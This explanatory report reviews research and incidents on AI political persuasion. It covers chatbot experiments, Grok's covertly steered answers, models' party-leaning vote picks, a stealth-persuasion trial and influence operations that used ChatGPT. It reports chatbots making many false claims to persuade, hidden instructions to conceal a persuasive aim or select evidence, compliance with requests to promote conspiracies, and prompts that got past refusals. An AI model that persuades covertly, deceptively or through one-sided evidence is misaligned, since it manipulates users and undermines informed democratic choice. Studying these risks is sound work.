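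The researchers also compared eight instructions on how to argue. A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, while one told to present facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, which is the 27% gain from prompting in the paper's summary. Two techniques that political campaigners value did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before making any argument.

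### More claims, fewer of them true

The instructions that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to make them more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the strength of the link is quite uncertain. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations may have contributed.

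Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It scored 81% of the claims above 50, which counted as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the late-March GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, while the number of claims rose from under 10 per conversation to more than 25. That works out at nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two under the other instructions.

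David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of good ones. On this account, the falsehoods result from making so many claims and do not themselves persuade. One test supports this explanation, since telling a large Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of how persuasive determined lying could be.

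Finally, the researchers estimated how persuasive the most effective methods could be in combination. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, then measured how far those participants' views had actually moved. The effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. A campaign that built a system for this purpose might do better than the best combinations in these experiments.

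### Voters during election campaigns

People may hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about one of 707 policy statements. Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) therefore ran experiments before three national elections. Each participant talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two main candidates. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

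In a study of 2,306 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Czarnek told Science in Poland (*AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*) that a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, but Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports 1.51 points. According to both accounts, the effect was roughly four times that of video ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

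The chatbots had much larger effects elsewhere, moving opposing voters by about 10 points in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that effects also reached double digits in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. A likely reason is that Americans had already heard much more about Trump than about psychedelics. If so, chatbots will have the most influence in local races and on obscure questions, where they may be the only source a voter consults.

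People can rate a candidate differently without changing their vote. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports Rand's estimate that about one in 10 people in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, said they had changed how they intended to vote. These are stated intentions, and about two thirds of the American effect on ratings had disappeared a month later. Still, political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and even that can matter in a close race.

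Facts seemed important here too. When the researchers stopped the chatbot from using them, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, although all had instructions to stick to facts. An AI model did the fact-checking and may have been biased, but politically balanced groups of ordinary people reached the same result. Czarnek suggests the models reproduce a pattern in what people share online, where American conservatives share more misleading material.

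### Newer models and campaign ads

The comparison with advertising in the election experiments relied on older studies with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested chatbots and a campaign video in the same experiment. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models, on a higher minimum wage and on whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. They measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale.

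In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for in-state tuition by 20.3 percentage points and the video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault left the video for that issue blank, so Chen and colleagues took a figure from an earlier study and adjusted it to 5.9 points. The chatbots also had more time, typically writing 614 words, whereas an ad of 30 to 60 seconds has room for perhaps 150. The comparison fairly tests how much each format can persuade someone who pays attention, but it doesn't show that a chatbot is more persuasive per minute.

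The second experiment, in November 2025, tested four of the most advanced models at the time. Each model argued against the participant's existing view. It was given either a plain instruction to persuade or the instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues had found most effective, which was to use facts.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
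| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Claude was the most persuasive overall in both experiments, and Grok was generally the least. The margins of error are so wide that only the gap between the top and the bottom is reasonably clear. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their evidence is weak. The two experiments recruited different people and gave the chatbots different tasks, and the newer models did not do obviously better than the older ones. All of these models have since been superseded.

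More surprisingly, the instruction to use facts nearly halved GPT-5's effect and also reduced that of the older GPT-4.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that the value of the instruction depends on the model. They also question the experiments in which Lin's team barred the chatbot from using facts, since such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that facts alone explain AI persuasion. They don't overturn the result of Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested more models and issues, but they make it risky to generalise that result to other models.

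Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate the tactics in 4,790 conversations. Opinions changed most in conversations where the chatbot suggested an action, such as signing a petition or calling a representative, while citing sources and numbers made no difference. The change of opinion could have led to the suggestion, because a chatbot may suggest calling a representative only once the user has started to agree with it.

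The models almost never refused to take part. In the second experiment, Claude declined once and discussed both sides of the argument instead. All the others followed the researchers' instructions.

### From opinions to petitions

A changed opinion is usually useful to a political campaign only if it leads to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. A chatbot tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. Signing required them to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. A comparison group talked with a chatbot about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

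The persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation an extra £0.08 on average from a bonus of between £0.50 and £4. These actions required little of participants, and the form appeared right after the conversation. Even so, the effects on signing match or exceed those of many earlier experiments, including some with canvassers who met people face to face.

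The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, so they don't show whether a person whose opinion changed was more likely to sign. They are also imprecise because there were so few conditions. By a standard approximation, the 95% intervals are about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong link remains possible.

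Two other results make a real difference between opinion and action more plausible. The instruction to use facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight at producing signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. The best instruction for producing signatures let the model combine all the strategies and had an effect of 23.7 points. Opinions also changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Someone who already strongly supports protecting trees has little room to become more favourable, but may never have signed anything.

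A chatbot may be most useful to a campaign for getting supporters to act. The methods for doing this also look less like honest argument. One strategy led people to imagine how they would regret doing nothing. Another got them to make a series of small commitments, so that refusing to sign would seem inconsistent. The chatbot also had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. All eight strategies worked, so campaigns don't need the more manipulative ones, but the results give them no reason to avoid those either.

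### When facts manipulate

Giving someone accurate, relevant facts neither deceives them nor exploits a weakness. A voter who changes her mind after learning about a policy has used her own judgement, even if the chatbot that informed her was set up to persuade her. Persuasion that relies on information can therefore be legitimate, and it is reassuring that it often works better than appeals to identity or emotion.

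False claims are an exception, especially when there are many of them. Users can't check 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation, so most have to judge the argument by how well supported it sounds, and false claims then count as much as true ones.

True claims can mislead as well, as Rand told Waldron, if the chatbot leaves out the rest. Suppose that ten equally good studies have examined whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs. Three found that it does and seven found that it doesn't. Suppose also that each study should double a reader's odds in favour of whatever it found. Someone who starts at even odds and hears about all ten should end up at

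$$2^{3} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{7} = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

which is a probability of about 6% that jobs are lost. If a chatbot mentions only the three studies that found losses, and she takes them for the whole of the evidence, her odds become 8 to 1, or 89%. Every statement she heard was true.

Whether a chatbot manipulates a user by selecting evidence depends largely on what the user believes about the chatbot. Voters expect a campaign leaflet to be one-sided and can discount it. Participants in the election experiments could do the same, because they knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. A user who expects a balanced answer has no reason to wonder what evidence the chatbot left out. Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic persuasion works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A single chatbot that secretly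 selects the evidence prevents this, even if everything it says is true.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

The same technique can also lead people away from false beliefs. In earlier work by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand, short conversations with a chatbot produced lasting reductions in belief in conspiracy theories, mainly because the chatbot could answer each person's specific claims with evidence. It would be odd to call this manipulation if the evidence is sound and people know they are talking to a chatbot.

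However, the technique does not depend on the conclusion being true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
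|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

The effects in the first two rows are all larger than one standard deviation (SD), which would be enormous for a political message. They are this large partly because everyone in these experiments started out unsure. Their initial ratings varied by only about 11 points, so a given change equals more SDs than it would in the general population.

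OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. When told to argue for the theory, the standard model did so in 97% of conversations. Participants rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking version's and considered the two versions about equally unbiased, so they had little ability to tell which one was misleading them.

Instructing the chatbot to be truthful cut the harmful effect by roughly two thirds and left the debunking about as effective as before. This seems to conflict with the finding of Hackenburg and colleagues that false claims add little to persuasion, probably because the subjects differ. Either side of a question such as the minimum wage can find plenty of true things to say, but a chatbot that argues for a false theory soon has to invent evidence. The chatbot told to be truthful still raised belief in false theories by 4.6 points, presumably in part by selecting facts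 that seemed to support them.

A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the damage, lowering belief to below its starting level. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. Providers can evidently train models to refuse such requests, though the models that Chen and colleagues tested almost never refused to argue about ordinary politics.

Debunking seems to work even before investigators have established much. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to kill Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot lowered belief in people's own theories about these events by 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with a conversation on another topic. It also did better than a plain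 list of the known facts. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and pointing out that an unanswered question isn't proof of a plot.

Evidence is mixed on whether talking with a debunking chatbot protects people against later conspiracy theories. Two months after the Trump experiment, participants who had talked with the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life. After the Kirk experiment, the debunking had no detectable effect on beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan, although general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower.

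## What happens when a provider steers political answers in secret

The participants in nearly all these persuasion experiments had come to discuss politics, but most people open a chatbot for other reasons. To influence them without their knowledge, a provider would have to insert its message into conversations about other subjects or slant its answers when they ask about politics.

### Grok in May 2025

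On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, a baseless claim that white people there are victims of organised mass killing. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary. Grok replied that the genocide claim was "highly debated" and brought up violence against white farmers and an anti-apartheid song.

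Users noticed quickly because the subject had nothing to do with their questions. Grok answers publicly on X, Musk's social network, so other people could read and compare the replies. The replies about South Africa stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m., directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, change how it reviews edits to them and monitor Grok around the clock, SpaceDaily reports. It did not say what happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

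xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier, when Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. As Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, a co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed the change through without approval. Both explanations may be true. Musk had himself accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", which is a reason to wonder whether the May edit reflected his wishes, but none of these reports contains evidence that he ordered it.

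If the edit was meant as propaganda, it was poorly designed, because a narrower instruction that applied only when someone asked about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for months.

### Telling instructions apart from training

A political slant can come from an instruction someone wrote or from training. A slant from training may be unintended, but companies can also train one into a model on purpose, which is the hardest case for outsiders to establish.

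After the May episode, xAI made Grok's instructions easier to study by posting its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing software code (The Decoder, 2025). In July, a new version of the prompts included instructions to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could substantiate them (Fortune, 2025).

The New York Times asked Grok the same 41 political questions at different times. Grok's answers moved to the right, especially on government and economics, and the changes often followed direct feedback from Musk, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The one interruption came in early July. After Grok published antisemitic posts and defended Hitler, xAI's first correction moved its answers sharply to the left for a few days, as heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative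 following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* describes. On 8 July, Grok answered that there were "potentially infinite" genders. By 11 July, when xAI told it not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media, Grok called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

Changes this fast almost certainly came from the instructions, since retraining a model takes longer. xAI also sold businesses a version without the editorial instructions, called "Unprompted Grok", which The Decoder reports gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. If both versions used the same underlying model, the system prompt explains the difference.

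But a published prompt doesn't explain everything a model does. Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. In one case its written reasoning included the line "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration", according to The Decoder, although the official prompt told it to seek sources representing all sides. xAI may have trained the model to defer to its owner. It also may not have intended this, and the model may have learned who owned xAI and treated his views as its own when asked for its opinion. xAI responded by editing the prompt again, telling Grok to provide its "own reasoned perspective" (Willison, 2025).

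Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two newer models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whom to vote for in nearly 500 races. It told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

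These percentages show how consistent the leanings are, not how strong. A model that rated every Democrat at 51 out of 100 and every Republican at 49 would name the Democrat every time it was forced to choose, but it could still write a balanced answer to almost any other question about the race.

The study also used the interface developers use to build their own products. The consumer apps declined to name a candidate, and OpenAI objected that most people would see these refusals. As Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, Parikh replied that simple prompts got around the refusals and produced largely the same choices.

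None of this shows that either company told its model to favour a party. Grok's choices depended heavily on web search. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, and without web access it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Begeek also reports that the researchers found extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some requests to Grok. So its leaning could come from training, its choice of sources, instructions or a mixture of these.

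Governments can limit chatbots' answers openly through law, even if users never learn which answers the law has changed. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, users soon found that its app would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Sometimes the app began an answer and then erased it, which suggests a filter separate from the model. But DeepSeek let anyone download R1, and people who ran it on their own computers, without the app's filter, still got refusals and official talking points, which must have come from training. Users can see a refusal, but they are unlikely to notice when a fluent answer leaves something out.

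### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

These cases show that companies and states can change what a chatbot tells people about politics, but they don't show whether people change their minds as a result. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with a much subtler instruction than the one that exposed the steering in Grok.

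The researchers built a chatbot platform resembling ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and voice, and recruited by email registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. They chose the issue of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. Few Americans hold firm views on UBI, and it can come up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or automation.

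For the first four weeks, everyone used the platform for ordinary purposes. Participants could import their preferences from another assistant, and the researchers paid them to complete weekly tasks such as planning a trip. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions for eight weeks. For 1,422 of them, the assistant secretly argued against their existing view of UBI. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant, and the remaining 632 also kept it but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey. During the eight weeks, the researchers paid participants for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

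The stealth persuasion came from a short addition to the system prompt. When a conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, the model was to mention UBI in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do so only once per conversation and had to leave UBI out if no opening arose. A second model checked these passages and deleted a reply's closing paragraph if the mention seemed forced.

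In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI, talked with a chatbot inside the survey, and then answered the questions again. The chatbot argued about UBI with whichever of the 632 people responded, and discussed autumn with everyone else. The table shows how far each treatment moved people towards the side the chatbot argued for, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

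| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in SD | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

For the last row, Velez and colleagues imagined a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. They counted supporters as yes votes and everyone else as no votes.

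The stealth effect is statistically significant only by the preregistered one-sided test, which looks for movement in the expected direction alone. Seven weekly surveys during the treatment detected no effect and no sign of one building up.

The models also argued for UBI more readily than against it. In an early test, they mentioned UBI in 8 of 40 conversations when the draft instructions told them to support it, but in only 2 of 40 when told to oppose it. The researchers rewrote both sets of instructions, but over the eight weeks, models told to support UBI still raised it in an average of 3.0 conversations per person, compared with 1.8 for models told to oppose it. Arguments against UBI also often began by acknowledging its benefits. Leanings from training can evidently weaken an attempt to steer a model the other way.

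### Why the effect was so small

The obvious explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant raised UBI in about 3.4% of the stealth group's 92,308 conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. To create more openings, the researchers then gave every participant an economics story in the platform's daily news digest and a set of suggested topics about money and the economy. This raised the share of the group that had seen a mention to 60% by the end. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken another 11 weeks.

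A simple equation separates how many people a message reaches from how well it works on them:

$$\text{average effect} = \text{share reached} \times \text{effect on those reached}$$

Velez and colleagues counted people as reached only if the assistant argued its assigned side in at least one of their conversations. This is stricter than the 60% figure, which includes any mention of UBI. The instruction raised the share of people reached by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those reached is 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.067 SD. (The paper gives 0.068, presumably from unrounded figures.) This calculation assumes that the instruction influenced people only through those conversations. If passing mentions also counted, dividing by 0.60 would give 0.057 SD.

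So rarity explains only part of the result. The overt conversation was about ten times as effective overall. Limited reach accounts for a factor of roughly two, and a weaker effect on the people reached accounts for a factor of about five. If everyone reached had moved as much as people did after the overt conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD, more than five times the observed figure.

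Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief aside persuades less than a sustained argument, which seems right. In a typical stealth conversation that raised UBI, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. The researchers also point out that more exposure did not make the assistant more persuasive. They used each person's conversations from before the treatment to predict how often the assistant would find an opening. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no further.

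That second argument is weak. If the effect had grown in proportion to the number of persuasive conversations, the top third would have moved by about 0.05 SD and the bottom third by about 0.02 SD. The experiment was too small to detect a difference of 0.03 SD reliably, so repeated exposure may still matter.

Timing probably explains some of the gap too. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, whereas a stealth participant might have last read about UBI weeks before being surveyed. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect faded to about 40% of its initial size after a month. If the overt effect on UBI faded as much, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 SD, only twice the stealth effect on those reached. A follow-up survey four weeks later could have tested this, but the researchers cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

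One of their later analyses points in the same direction. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD. This group was not randomly chosen, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### When the user raises the subject

A smaller experiment on the same platform may be more relevant to what a provider could do. In July, during the four weeks before the main treatment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, a hidden instruction told the model to argue that social media is good for mental health, search for favourable studies, not mention harms unless asked, and never reveal its aim. For the other half, the instruction was to give a balanced account.

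The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one, five times the stealth effect on UBI and almost half the effect of the overt conversation. The effect of the slanted version had fallen to 0.10 SD three weeks later and was no longer detectable by the final survey, about nine weeks after the instruction ended. Most of the change came from lower agreement that heavy use harms young people and that scientists consider social media harmful.

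The comparison with UBI is rough because this pilot covered a different subject and the researchers had not registered it in advance. It still suggests that secrecy itself did not cause the weak effect in the main experiment. A hidden slant worked reasonably well when people were already discussing the subject and the assistant could present a full case. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure gives the provider the same opportunity without payment.

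### What users noticed

Even with the restrained instruction, the stealth group rated the platform as more biased (by 0.12 SD) and more intent on persuading them (by 0.13 SD) than users of the ordinary assistant did. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD each, which is about 0.14 points on the five-point scale for continued use. The overt conversation raised the perception that the chatbot was trying to persuade by much more, 1.55 SD.

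Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent, since users who sense bias may move to a rival. The evidence for this is weak. The stealth group trusted the platform about as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages. The message count is a poor measure of whether they would have left, because the researchers were paying them for regular use. A drop of 0.14 points in stated willingness also seems unlikely to deter a provider whose owner cares strongly about an election. Participants also knew from the start that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

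### How often people discuss elections with chatbots

The share of people a provider could reach in an election depends on how many discuss politics with its chatbot. In a week of late September 2026, 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, which would be about 25 of the 250,000 conversations sampled. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, about 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms.

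Other figures look quite different because they use different definitions or dates.

| American conversations with Claude in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Politics as the topic, April and May | about 0.5% |
| Touching on politics, policy or social issues, late September | 5.75% |
| About elections or voting, late September | 0.51% |
| Touching on politics, Election Day | about 10% |
| About elections or voting, Election Day | over 5% |

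The first row comes from freesystems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which sorted conversations by topic and found politics about as common as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The share of political conversations rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, compared with states that voted later. The Election Day figures come from Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). They are about ten times the September rate for elections and voting, so a provider's best opportunity to influence voters comes at the end of a campaign, when little time remains for the effect to fade or for anyone to expose the steering.

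Even a low share of conversations can include many users. If 0.51% of conversations concern elections and someone has ten conversations a week for eight weeks, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0051)^{80} \approx 0.34$$

This answer would be right only if election questions were spread evenly across users, but a minority probably asks most of them. In a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults, 8% said they were using chatbots for election information (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Most of that 8% had looked for information about candidates or issues, as Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*.

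With that 8%, we can use the earlier equation to estimate roughly how much slanted answers could shift a national vote. If all of these people used the same assistant, and it moved them as much as the overt conversation moved views on UBI, the average effect would be 0.08 × 21, or about 1.7 percentage points. But people hold firmer views on candidates than on UBI. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, one in 25 people reported a changed voting intention, and using that rate instead gives an effect of about 0.3 points. Both estimates are high, because several companies share the market and a covert slant would probably persuade less than an open argument.

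Shifts of that size would matter only in close races, but these are fairly common. Lesser-known contests may be more exposed, since Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote on judges and ballot measures.

### How reassuring the experiment is

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Their conclusion is convincing for messages that a provider inserts into unrelated conversations. Their study even made such persuasion easier than it would normally be by paying people to keep talking, choosing an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and adding prompts about the economy when exposure was too low. More divisive subjects offered fewer chances to insert a message, because immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, compared with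 1.8% for economic problems.

They also write that a company would need overt persuasion to have a meaningful effect, but their evidence for this is weaker. Their main experiment tested one cautious instruction on one issue. They did not give the model biased sources or train it to persuade, although Hackenburg and colleagues found that such training can make a model more persuasive. Participants had known the platform for only four weeks before the treatment began. In the social media pilot, a more forceful hidden instruction that also steered the assistant's searches had a considerably larger effect on people who were discussing the subject anyway.

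The average effect was small, but the interval for the imagined ballot runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the experiment can't distinguish between no effect on votes and one large enough to decide many elections. A provider that wanted a larger effect could steer answers towards one party across many issues instead of one. As Velez and colleagues point out, this would also change many more answers, giving outside auditors more chances to detect the steering.

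## How outside propagandists get AI to produce and repeat their claims

A provider can slant its assistant's political answers with a hidden instruction in the system prompt. Foreign governments and campaigners usually have no access to that prompt, but they can ask a chatbot to write their material, as any customer can, or publish claims where other people's assistants will find them. Researchers use the term "influence operation" for an organised effort to shape opinion, usually one that hides who is behind it.

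For AI to help such an operation from start to finish, someone has to produce a claim and publish it, and an assistant has to pick it up from the web or its training data and include it in an answer. A claim can fail to get through any of these steps. The best evidence about how operators produce claims comes from AI providers, because they can read what the operators type into their systems.

### Two operations that used ChatGPT

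On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one run from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian operation "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators were trying to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to unnamed superiors. They also used it to make some propaganda, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of this material circulated online, and that some of the operation's false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

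People did most of the other work. The operators used the invented name Mia Clark to run a "Social Research Center" that published more than 60 articles. Lautman (2026) notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that many contained original research. The centre's employees in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

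The operators needed little more than an email address for the operation's most successful fake. By their own account, they posed as an education authority in Lima in May 2026 and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After the story reached the Polish press, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from the country.

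The Iranian operation used AI for more of what readers saw. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this would have been much harder for an Iranian operation a few years ago, because the writing had to sound authentic enough for real outlets to publish it.

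OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread into public discussion. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian operation received a 5, the highest rating of any operation OpenAI has disrupted. The Iranian articles received a 4, and the accompanying social media comments received a 2.

A high rating doesn't show that an operation reached many people or that AI contributed much to it. The Russian operation reached Category 5 because a politician responded to the Bandera story. In the Peruvian case, AI may have contributed little more than the boastful memo about it. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warns against taking their reports at face value. One outlet that ran the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but nobody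 has published figures for how many people read them. The comments drew few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years. Those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. One operation from China planted long articles in Latin American media, perhaps by paying for them, and OpenAI rated it Category 4. Another tried to stir up opposition to American data centres, but OpenAI found no sign that it spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

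### More material, unclear effect

A provider can only report on its own customers. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, September 2026) describes operations by Iran, China and groups in Israel that used freely downloadable Chinese models, in most cases with the safeguards switched off. Hundreds of AI agents (programs that can operate software on their own) opened fake accounts on networks such as Instagram and X and filled them with false posts. The campaigns were crude, and they automated what OpenAI has found to be the less effective kind of operation, so a large increase in fake accounts need not make them much more influential.

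Looking at the whole field, DiResta (2026) similarly concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether these campaigns change public opinion. Her examples include Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral.

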